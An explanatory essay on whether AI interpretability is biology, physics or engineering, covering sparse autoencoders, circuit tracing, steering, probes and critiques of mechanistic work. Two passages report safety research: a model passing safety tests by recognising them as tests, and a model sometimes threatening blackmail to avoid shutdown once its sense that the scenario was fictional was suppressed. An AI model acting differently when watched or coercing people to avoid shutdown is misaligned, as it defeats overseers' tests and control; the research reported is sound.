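# Biology, Physics or Engineering: What Kind of Science Is AI Interpretability?

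## What interpretability studies and what a framing decides

Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Much of the recent work is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use that term for work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise, or handle inputs absent from its training data.

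Interpretability is a young field, and its researchers disagree about what kind of discipline it is. Some study a network as biologists study an organism, some look for general laws as physicists do, and some build tools as engineers do and judge them by the tasks they solve. As a result, two researchers can disagree about whether the same experiment was worth doing.

### Full access without understanding

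A neural network is a long calculation. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of artificial neurons. The final layer produces one more token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the numbers 2 and 3 arrive and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 0.4. The weights stay the same whatever the user types, but the numbers each layer computes, called its activations, change with the input.

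Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones and corrects them in small steps, in the simplest case by the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L measures the network's error on its data, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The rule fits on one line, but a modern language model has hundreds of billions of weights, according to Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

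Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can write down a neural network's architecture, data, error measure and learning rule, and can record every weight and activation during training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. The common term "black box" is therefore misleading, since on their account the obstacle to understanding these networks is complexity and has little to do with opacity. The ingredients interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions, and nobody has found a simple description of natural data such as text or photographs.

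They are writing about training, but the same holds for the finished network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but would still have to work out why it rains. Simon and colleagues make the same point on a smaller scale by asking the reader to try writing a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using only a photograph's pixel values. A trained network is such a function, and anyone with the weights can print it out in full, but the printout does not explain how the function works.

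Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Running the network also yields its output, but that is observation, not prediction. Guessing its behaviour from how a person would do the task is risky. The same review mentions image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them.

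### The basic concepts

Researchers therefore look for larger and more meaningful units than single weights, usually features. A feature is a pattern of activation that they take to represent one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The exact definition is in dispute. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that the word sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input (the bridge itself). Below, it means the component.

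Some early work studied networks neuron by neuron, and *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) argued that the connections between neurons reveal meaningful algorithms. Studying single neurons would be easier if each carried exactly one feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of one neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

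A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, the activations of two neurons mark a point on a plane. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three that are 120 degrees apart. If the first feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. If negative readings count as zero, the three features do not interfere with each other as long as only one is active. If two are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the arrangement works only for features that rarely occur together. It also means that neither neuron corresponds to a single feature.

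A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It rewrites a set of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large dictionary, and each f gives the strength of that direction for the input at hand. Training favours an accurate reconstruction of x in which almost every f is zero. The few directions left over are the active features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features in this way from a language model with a single layer, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The ≈ sign should not be overlooked. Some of x always goes missing, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,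 see no sign that the error will go away.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that researchers think performs one part of a network's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

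They had traced this circuit in a more readable approximation of the model, so they checked it in the original with an intervention, which means changing something inside a network and observing the effect on its output. Without changing the prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

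Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, to change the model's behaviour. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude in which it had boosted the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked this version for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

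A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept they chose in advance. For example, they could feed a network a few thousand film reviews and train a probe to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones using only the activations. If the probe also works on new reviews, the activations contain information about whether a review is favourable. Probes find correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, so researchers have to intervene in the network to learn whether it uses that information.

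### Three framings

A framing is a view of what kind of discipline interpretability is. Adopting one settles what the field studies, what a typical result looks like, and how to tell success from failure.

In the biological framing, researchers study a particular trained network much as a zoologist studies a particular species. The typical result is a detailed case study of how the network handles one behaviour or a few inputs. It succeeds if it reveals a previously unknown mechanism that holds up under intervention. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, features to cells and their tools to a microscope, though they caution against taking the cell comparison too literally. "This is very much a biological type of analysis," their co-author Josh Batson told MIT Technology Review, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*.

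Under the physical framing, researchers study what many networks have in common, above all how they learn. The typical result is a short mathematical law about something measurable, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, and the law succeeds if its numerical predictions match experiment. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for learning mechanics. They write that mechanistic interpretability aims to be the biology of deep learning, and that learning mechanics "should aspire to be its physics". This wording treats physics as a separate field alongside interpretability. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes physics within interpretability and describes the physicist's dream as a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

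In the engineering framing, the object of study is a problem to solve, and the typical result is a technique that solves it. Researchers test the technique on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for their actual goal. The technique also has to beat a baseline, the simplest method that might do the job. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted this approach after they stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of networks. They would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing safety tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly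 8%.

How one judges the Dallas experiment depends heavily on the framing. In the biological framing, the switch from Austin to Sacramento is a good result in itself because it confirms an intermediate step that nobody could see from the outside. A physicist would want to know whether all large models develop such steps, and whether some quantity predicts when they do. An engineer would ask what anyone can now do with Claude 3.5 Haiku that they could not do by rewording the prompt.

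Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how small the approximation error was for a given number of active features. They now think they learned little from this, because nobody could say what a lower error was good for. They learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs a powerful tool for finding things in a model that nobody was looking for, which is the use a biologist would care about most.

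### A natural science of man-made things

Biologists and physicists mostly study things that nobody made, so it seems odd to study a language model, which is a commercial product, the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call interpretability "the strange science", also find it odd that researchers run experiments on networks, which are mathematical objects and would usually be studied by proof.

Their answer is that neural networks are grown, not built. Sharkey and colleagues similarly say that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The LessWrong post compares a network to a bonsai, which seems apt because the gardener who shaped the tree cannot tell you how its cells work. Other sciences have also started from machines. Simon and colleagues mention that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that aeroplanes helped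 to motivate aerodynamic theory. But thermodynamics became important because it holds for much more than steam engines, and interpretability researchers still have to show whether findings about one network hold for others.

The artificial origin of networks does make a difference in one respect. A zoologist has to study the animal as it is, but a developer who finds a network unreadable can try to build a more readable one. Sharkey and colleagues count this as a separate line of interpretability research with a long history. Nanda and colleagues doubt that such designs will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

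### Which framing describes the field, and which should guide it

Which framing describes current work is a separate question from which one should guide it. There is a fair amount of agreement on the first question. Simon and colleagues, who want a physics of deep learning, call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on simple laws. They also report a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. The LessWrong post argues for physics but still calls the biological approach the mainstream one. The labels are rough, though. A commenter on the post objected that some biologically motivated approaches use the formalism of statistical physics.

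None of this settles what researchers ought to do. A field can be qualitative because it is young or because its subject is hard to describe mathematically, and Simon and colleagues themselves think that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe that way. Nanda and colleagues' advice is for people who want artificial general intelligence to go well and want their work to be useful within about ten years. They accept that much of the advice matters less to someone who only wants to understand networks, though they would still want that person to check every insight against an objective task.

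A commenter on their Alignment Forum post rejects this way of choosing research altogether, arguing that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a real difficulty for anyone who picks projects by expected payoff. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. To judge whether following curiosity is a good policy, one would also have to count the people who did so for ten years and found nothing.

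## Neural networks studied as organisms

The case for studying a neural network the way a biologist studies an animal starts from a comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection follows a simple principle, yet it has produced eyes, kidneys and immune systems that took biologists centuries to work out. Training also follows a simple rule, and Lindsey and colleagues argue that it likewise produces mechanisms far more complicated than the rule itself. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

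- Training is a simple process, but the mechanisms it produces are intricate.
- Nobody designs those mechanisms.
- Anyone who wants to know them therefore has to observe a trained network and take it apart.

There is good evidence that the mechanisms are intricate. When the model added two numbers, Lindsey's team found one pathway that worked out the last digit of the sum and another that estimated its size. They found several such parallel pathways in almost every prompt they studied, and they name complexity as their most consistent finding.

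Developers choose a neural network's number of layers and its learning rule, but not what any particular neuron will respond to. For example, Olah and colleagues found neurons in an image classifier that respond when one side of an image patch is smooth and the other is full of fine detail. The researchers did not expect these neurons and did not understand them at first, but they now think the neurons help to detect the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background.

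The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a physicist might hope to derive the mechanisms from the learning rule and the data, and an engineer might guess a mechanism from the task and check it. History gives the biologists some support. The fact that natural selection shaped the heart does not explain how it pumps, and William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood by dissection and experiment more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

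Researchers can guess wrong about how a model works. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected it to pick a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like this in only about half the poems they examined, and they do not know whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it.

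### Three claims modelled on cell theory

*Zoom In*, the 2020 essay in which Olah's team described those edge-finding neurons, is an early manifesto for this way of working. Its model was Theodor Schwann, who published three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a separate entity and a building block. Schwann also claimed that cells form much as crystals do, which was badly wrong. Olah's team thought bold claims were worth making even at that risk, and offered three of their own about neural networks:

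- Features are the fundamental unit, and each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. (The team had only anecdotal evidence for this, and thought their research could survive without it.)

Most of their evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the unexpected edge-finding neurons. Their most careful example is a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. They borrowed several of their tests from neuroscientists who study vision. They collected the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, and drew artificial curves to see which ones it responded to. They also rotated a photograph until one neuron stopped responding and the next neuron in the family started.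 None of these tests is specific to curves, so they could be used on any feature.

Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah's team called this a major challenge in 2020. By 2025, Lindsey's team, which included Olah, was studying features that a second network had learned instead of individual neurons.

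### The Dallas example step by step

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. The output alone cannot show which of these happened.

Lindsey's team began by building a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the network that they could study in its place. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The team trained a second network to replace the neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active on any one prompt. They copied the attention patterns from the original and held them fixed. For each prompt, they then added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make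 up the difference between the two models.

They used the replacement model to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output for one prompt, and removed whatever contributed little. They labelled each feature by reading passages of text in which it was active, and grouped related features by hand. For example, one group responded to the word "capital", while another, labelled "say a capital", made the model more likely to output the name of a capital city.

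The simplified graph has two branches. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features. In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The branches meet at a group of features that promotes the word "Austin".

So far this was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, the team suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that depended on them, but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These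 results are what one would expect if one branch supplies the state and the other supplies the kind of answer.

Swapping Texas for California was a better test, because a memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced the answer "Sacramento". The team also tried places that are not American states, and some of these swaps worked only with a stronger intervention.

The model also seems to have memorised the answer, since the graph contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features that skip Texas. Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop, in which one component acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, and both routes have the same effect. Such loops are common in living systems. The swap shows that the Texas step can override the shortcut when researchers intervene on it strongly enough, but it does not show how much each route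 contributes when nobody intervenes.

To avoid fooling themselves, the team fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They also admit that some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Their method holds the layers up to a chosen point at the altered values, so the effects on features in those layers have to match the graph's direct predictions. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which could have contradicted the graph.

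### From one sentence to fifty

One sentence about Texas is thin evidence about how a model reasons in general. Sixteen months later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the same idea on more prompts and with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later. The calculation at layer ℓ is

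J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h(final, t′) is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. The average runs over many token positions and a thousand prompts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list, mostly of words.

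On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model used this word, the team swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The team then ran 50 two-step prompts of this kind, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain a bit of "6", in which case the swap would have inserted part of the answer itself. To check, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests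 that the model uses the spider step before it has worked out the number of legs. So the Dallas result looks like an example of something fairly common in these models. But the swap failed in at least 30% of trials, and in those cases the lens may have captured the intermediate step poorly, or the model may not have relied on it.

Gurnee's team also made a larger biological comparison, to global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the other processes can read. The team argue that a small part of the model's activity, which they call the J-space, plays a similar role. The J-space consists of what a few lens directions (usually no more than 25 at once) can represent, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

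Some interpretability experiments resemble lesion studies, in which neurologists learn what a brain region does by observing what patients lose when it is destroyed. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when researchers removed the most active contents of Claude's J-space, it still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

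The resemblance to a brain is only partial, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Global workspace theory gives an important role to signals that loop back through the brain, whereas a language model shares information within a single pass through its layers. The model also lacks clearly separate input processors. The team take no position on whether it has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey while the report was still being revised, partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions. Both helped develop the workspace theory, so the comparison gave the project properties to test and also brought in critics who knew the theory.

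### Where the analogy breaks down

Lindsey and colleagues propose that features are the building blocks of a network as cells are of an organism, but they warn that cells are well defined and features are not. A cell has a membrane, so two people looking through a microscope will mostly agree on how many cells they see. A feature has no such boundary, and researchers keep changing the definition. *Zoom In* defined a feature as a direction among the neurons of one layer. Five years later, a feature was one of 30 million units in a network that the researchers had trained themselves, and several of those units might share what a person would call a single concept. The Jacobian lens ties each direction to a single token, so unless researchers extend the method, it misses many concepts that take more than one token to write.

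Labels hide some of this fuzziness. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question. The biological framing can probably accommodate this, since biologists have learned a great deal about genes and species while arguing over how to define them. But interpretability does not yet have an agreed unit like the one that made cell theory so useful.

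In other ways a network is easier to study than any animal. No two mice are the same, so a biologist needs groups of them to tell a drug's effect from ordinary variation. An interpretability researcher can copy a network and run it twice on the same input, changing one thing in the second run. When the answer switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the swap was the only difference between the two runs. The standard of evidence ought to be higher as a result, since a small sample is hard to excuse when running another hundred prompts is so easy.

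Not everyone has this advantage, however. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outsiders cannot rerun the Dallas experiment on the original model and can only try the methods on models with public weights. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small example on an open model.

Anyone who has a network's weights can also read every one of them. In InceptionV1, the weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a curve of positive numbers, with small negative numbers or zeros around it. The later neuron adds up short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Olah's team point out that claims about how a small enough circuit behaves become a matter of mathematical reasoning. Biologists can rarely say that about any part of an animal. But the advantage shrinks as networks grow, and Lindsey's team had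 to settle for graphs that each describe how the model processes a single prompt.

Training also differs from evolution because it adjusts a single network to reduce its error, while evolution works on populations whose members vary. Developers can keep a copy of the network from every stage of training, whereas the fossil record is incomplete. Gurnee's team compared Claude before and after the later training that made it an assistant. The J-space existed before that training, but its contents changed. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, the word "dangerous" appeared in the trained assistant's J-space while the model was still processing the message. In the earlier version, it appeared only after the reply had begun.

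### Borrowing the methods of the life sciences

Comparing neural networks to organisms can suggest good research methods even if the analogy is loose. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers do better to investigate it as an organism than as a technical artefact. They criticize the usual practice in the wider field of explainable AI, which is to pick a tool to suit one situation. One such tool, LIME, estimates which parts of an input mattered most to a particular decision. That can be useful, but researchers learn little from it about how the system works as a whole or what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

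Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers could fool it by sticking a written label on an object, so that it classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and that it does not help much to learn that the label influenced the decision. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who thought of putting a label on an apple could have found the flaw without looking inside the model, but knowing about these neurons gives a reason to try it.

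Kästner and Crook mainly want to borrow a way of organising research from the life sciences. Biologists break a behaviour down into smaller functions (decomposition), work out which part of the organism performs each one (localisation), and sometimes put the parts back together to check their understanding (recomposition). Olah and his collaborators did all of this with curve detection. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back towards the input. They also considered whether the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They ruled this out by showing that the neurons responded to artificial curves in different colours, including filled-in ones.

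Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a network by hand so that it would detect curves by the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a false hypothesis would very probably fail.

This is some of the best evidence for the biological approach, because it is hard to build a working copy of something from a wrong explanation. But it concerns a fairly simple function in an old image classifier, and the circuit has about 50,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model. Kästner and Crook hope that the same kind of understanding will make AI systems safer and help to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that human overseers understand the high-risk systems they supervise. They describe the curve circuit as a proof of principle, which seems right,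 but it does not show that the method will scale.

### The objection from complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Hiscott, argues that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. Scientists who study such systems usually start at a higher level. Meteorologists do not forecast by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

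They add an argument from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, it should have been possible to build a much simpler model. A short explanation will therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think this research has a poor record. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found sentences that strongly activated a single neuron and seemed to share a clear pattern, but with a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott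 describe the returns from a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it.

In its place, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves. In support, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how the whole is organised.

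Lindsey and colleagues themselves think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and that their own diagrams leave out most of those mechanisms. The compression argument works well against attempts to describe a whole language model in a paragraph, but less well against explanations of one behaviour. A textbook can explain in a page how the heart pumps without describing every cell, and the curve circuit's discoverers could describe in a few sentences the procedure its 50,000 weights carry out. Top-down methods also compress, so a single direction for honesty will miss unusual cases too, perhaps more of them than a circuit would.

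Two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott published, Lindsey's team had given a reason to start from the bottom. To look for honesty in a network, a researcher has to think of honesty first. A simple tool such as a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis, but Lindsey's team expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder. When they studied the rhyming couplet, for example, they started with the wrong idea, and the attribution graph led them to a better one. They still regard top-down methods as complementary.

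It is also unclear whether biology belongs on the top-down side. Hendrycks and Hiscott list biologists among the scientists who begin with higher-level characteristics, and ecologists often do. But the title of *Zoom In* refers to cases in which a closer look opened up a new science, such as the discovery of cells under the microscope. Meteorology has done well without tracking individual molecules, but medicine relies heavily on knowledge of cells. Nobody has shown whether studying language models is more like meteorology or medicine in this respect, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

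The dispute is partly about a label. Kästner and Crook had already counted representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, because they define the field by its coordinated way of investigating, whatever the size of the parts. The Jacobian lens is just as hard to classify. Anthropic's researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers turned off the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This result is useful for interpreting the safety test, and it weakens the claim that looking inside models has yielded almost nothing. However, the researchers used directions that span many neurons and a theory about whole brains, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

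### What counts as success

Olah's team wrote *Zoom In* partly because researchers disagreed about how to judge interpretability work. Some wanted a benchmark that would score each method, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped the people who used them. The team suggested using the standard of the natural sciences instead, which is to make falsifiable claims about a particular network.

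By that standard, progress means learning how a network does something that nobody had understood before. Discovering the planned rhyme counts as progress even if no one ever uses the finding. Extending a finding from one case to many also counts, as when Gurnee's team went from a handful of examples to 50 prompts. New tools count too, but Lindsey's team judge a tool mostly by what it lets people discover, as one would judge a microscope. They accept that theirs gives a satisfying answer on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

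Rigor in this framing depends largely on testing explanations in ways that could prove them wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if they edit its weights. They should also rule out rival explanations and look for more than one kind of evidence, as Olah's team did with the curve detectors. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku meets part of this standard. The researchers settled their labels before they intervened, but they did not register their hypotheses in advance or compare them blind. They say they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call that judgment subjective. Medical researchers take such precautions routinely, and they would be easier to take with a network because anyone with the weights can rerun it as often as they like.

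A satisfying result explains the steps between input and output in a way a person can follow, and includes an intervention that changes the output as the explanation predicts. The Dallas example does both. The explanation does not have to hold for other models, just as a zoologist who discovers how bats find prey does not have to show that owls do the same. Kästner and Crook have a more demanding standard, since they want to know how the whole system is organised. Lindsey and colleagues are far from that, and say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

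## When a plausible mechanism is a just-so story

A false account of a network's inner steps can be as easy to follow as a true one. Critics sometimes call such accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the leopard got his spots and the camel got his hump.

An explanation of a network is a just-so story if researchers accept it because it fits what they observed, without a test that it could have failed and that would have ruled out a rival explanation. A just-so story may still be true, because the term describes how well researchers tested the explanation.

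### The original charge in biology

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists who broke an organism into separate traits and made up a story for each about why natural selection had favoured it. These biologists explained apparent flaws as trade-offs between competing demands, so even flaws counted as adaptations. Gould and Lewontin also faulted them for relying on plausibility alone and not considering alternatives.

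When a dome rests on rounded arches, the arches leave tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of its arches, though their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many traits of organisms were by-products too.

The essay was controversial. *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller, 1995) parodied its title and called the essay a "rhetorical programme". Gould later said, in remarks published by Edge, that he had meant to attack only the idea that natural selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself. On that reading, some adaptive stories are true, but each needs its own evidence.

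Much of this applies to neural networks too. Interpretability researchers also divide a system into parts and label each one, and they can also explain away evidence against their account. For example, if removing a supposedly important component changes nothing, they can say that another component took over. This does happen, and McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect in 2023, but without separate evidence of the takeover, researchers could defend any proposed circuit this way. Neural networks can also have by-products, since their activations may contain information that the network never uses.

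Gould and Lewontin's complaint that biologists confused a trait's present use with the reason it evolved applies less well to interpretability. Male tyrannosaurs may have used their tiny front legs to excite females, they joked, but that would not explain why the legs got so small. Interpretability researchers mostly ask what a component does now, and they can test their answer by changing the component, so they have less excuse than paleontologists for an untested story.

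### Patterns that depend on the text examined

Researchers usually label a neuron or feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, so the label depends on which passages they searched. The BERT neurons that Hendrycks and Hiscott mention are the best-known example. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied these neurons in 2021 and called the effect an interpretability illusion.

This can still happen with newer tools. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports numerous mistakes in labelling the features the model uses for addition. One feature seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the numbers that followed it in ordinary text. Tests on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other features handle sums such as 7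 + 8, which also end in 5.

They could correct this label because they could write out every case. Nobody can do that for the features involved in refusing a request, and Ameisen's team expect those to be much harder to label.

### Interventions that work by an unusual route

Intervening on a component can show what it does and not only what it correlates with, but the intervention may also make the network use a pathway that it does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for experiments that change activations along a single direction. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, summarise it as the risk of activating dormant pathways.

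An example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron x is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, but nothing later in the network reads x. Neuron y would push the network towards a plural verb, but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. Other parts of the network determine the verb form.

A researcher suspects that the network stores number along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. To test this, they take the reading along the diagonal from a plural sentence, where the activations are (1, 0), and write it into a singular sentence, where they are (−1, 0). The readings are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the change is

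(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Neuron y is now 1, which never happens on ordinary sentences, and the verb becomes plural. The researcher concludes that the diagonal carries the subject's number. But x has no effect on the verb, and y carries no information about the subject.

Wu and colleagues defended their method against this criticism in 2024, partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the network's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to change the network's answers, but not if the aim is to learn how the network normally produces them.

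The experiments on Claude raise a similar worry, because some of them push features well beyond their usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms. With the synonym features at six times their normal activation, the model gave a synonym in each language. The switch happened at about four times in all three languages. That consistency is some evidence of a real shared mechanism, but the evidence would be stronger if the swap had worked at normal strength.

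### Many explanations that fit equally well

Even a researcher who avoids both mistakes may find several explanations that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidates.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check that the first is 1 and the second is not, or that the second is 1 and the first is not.

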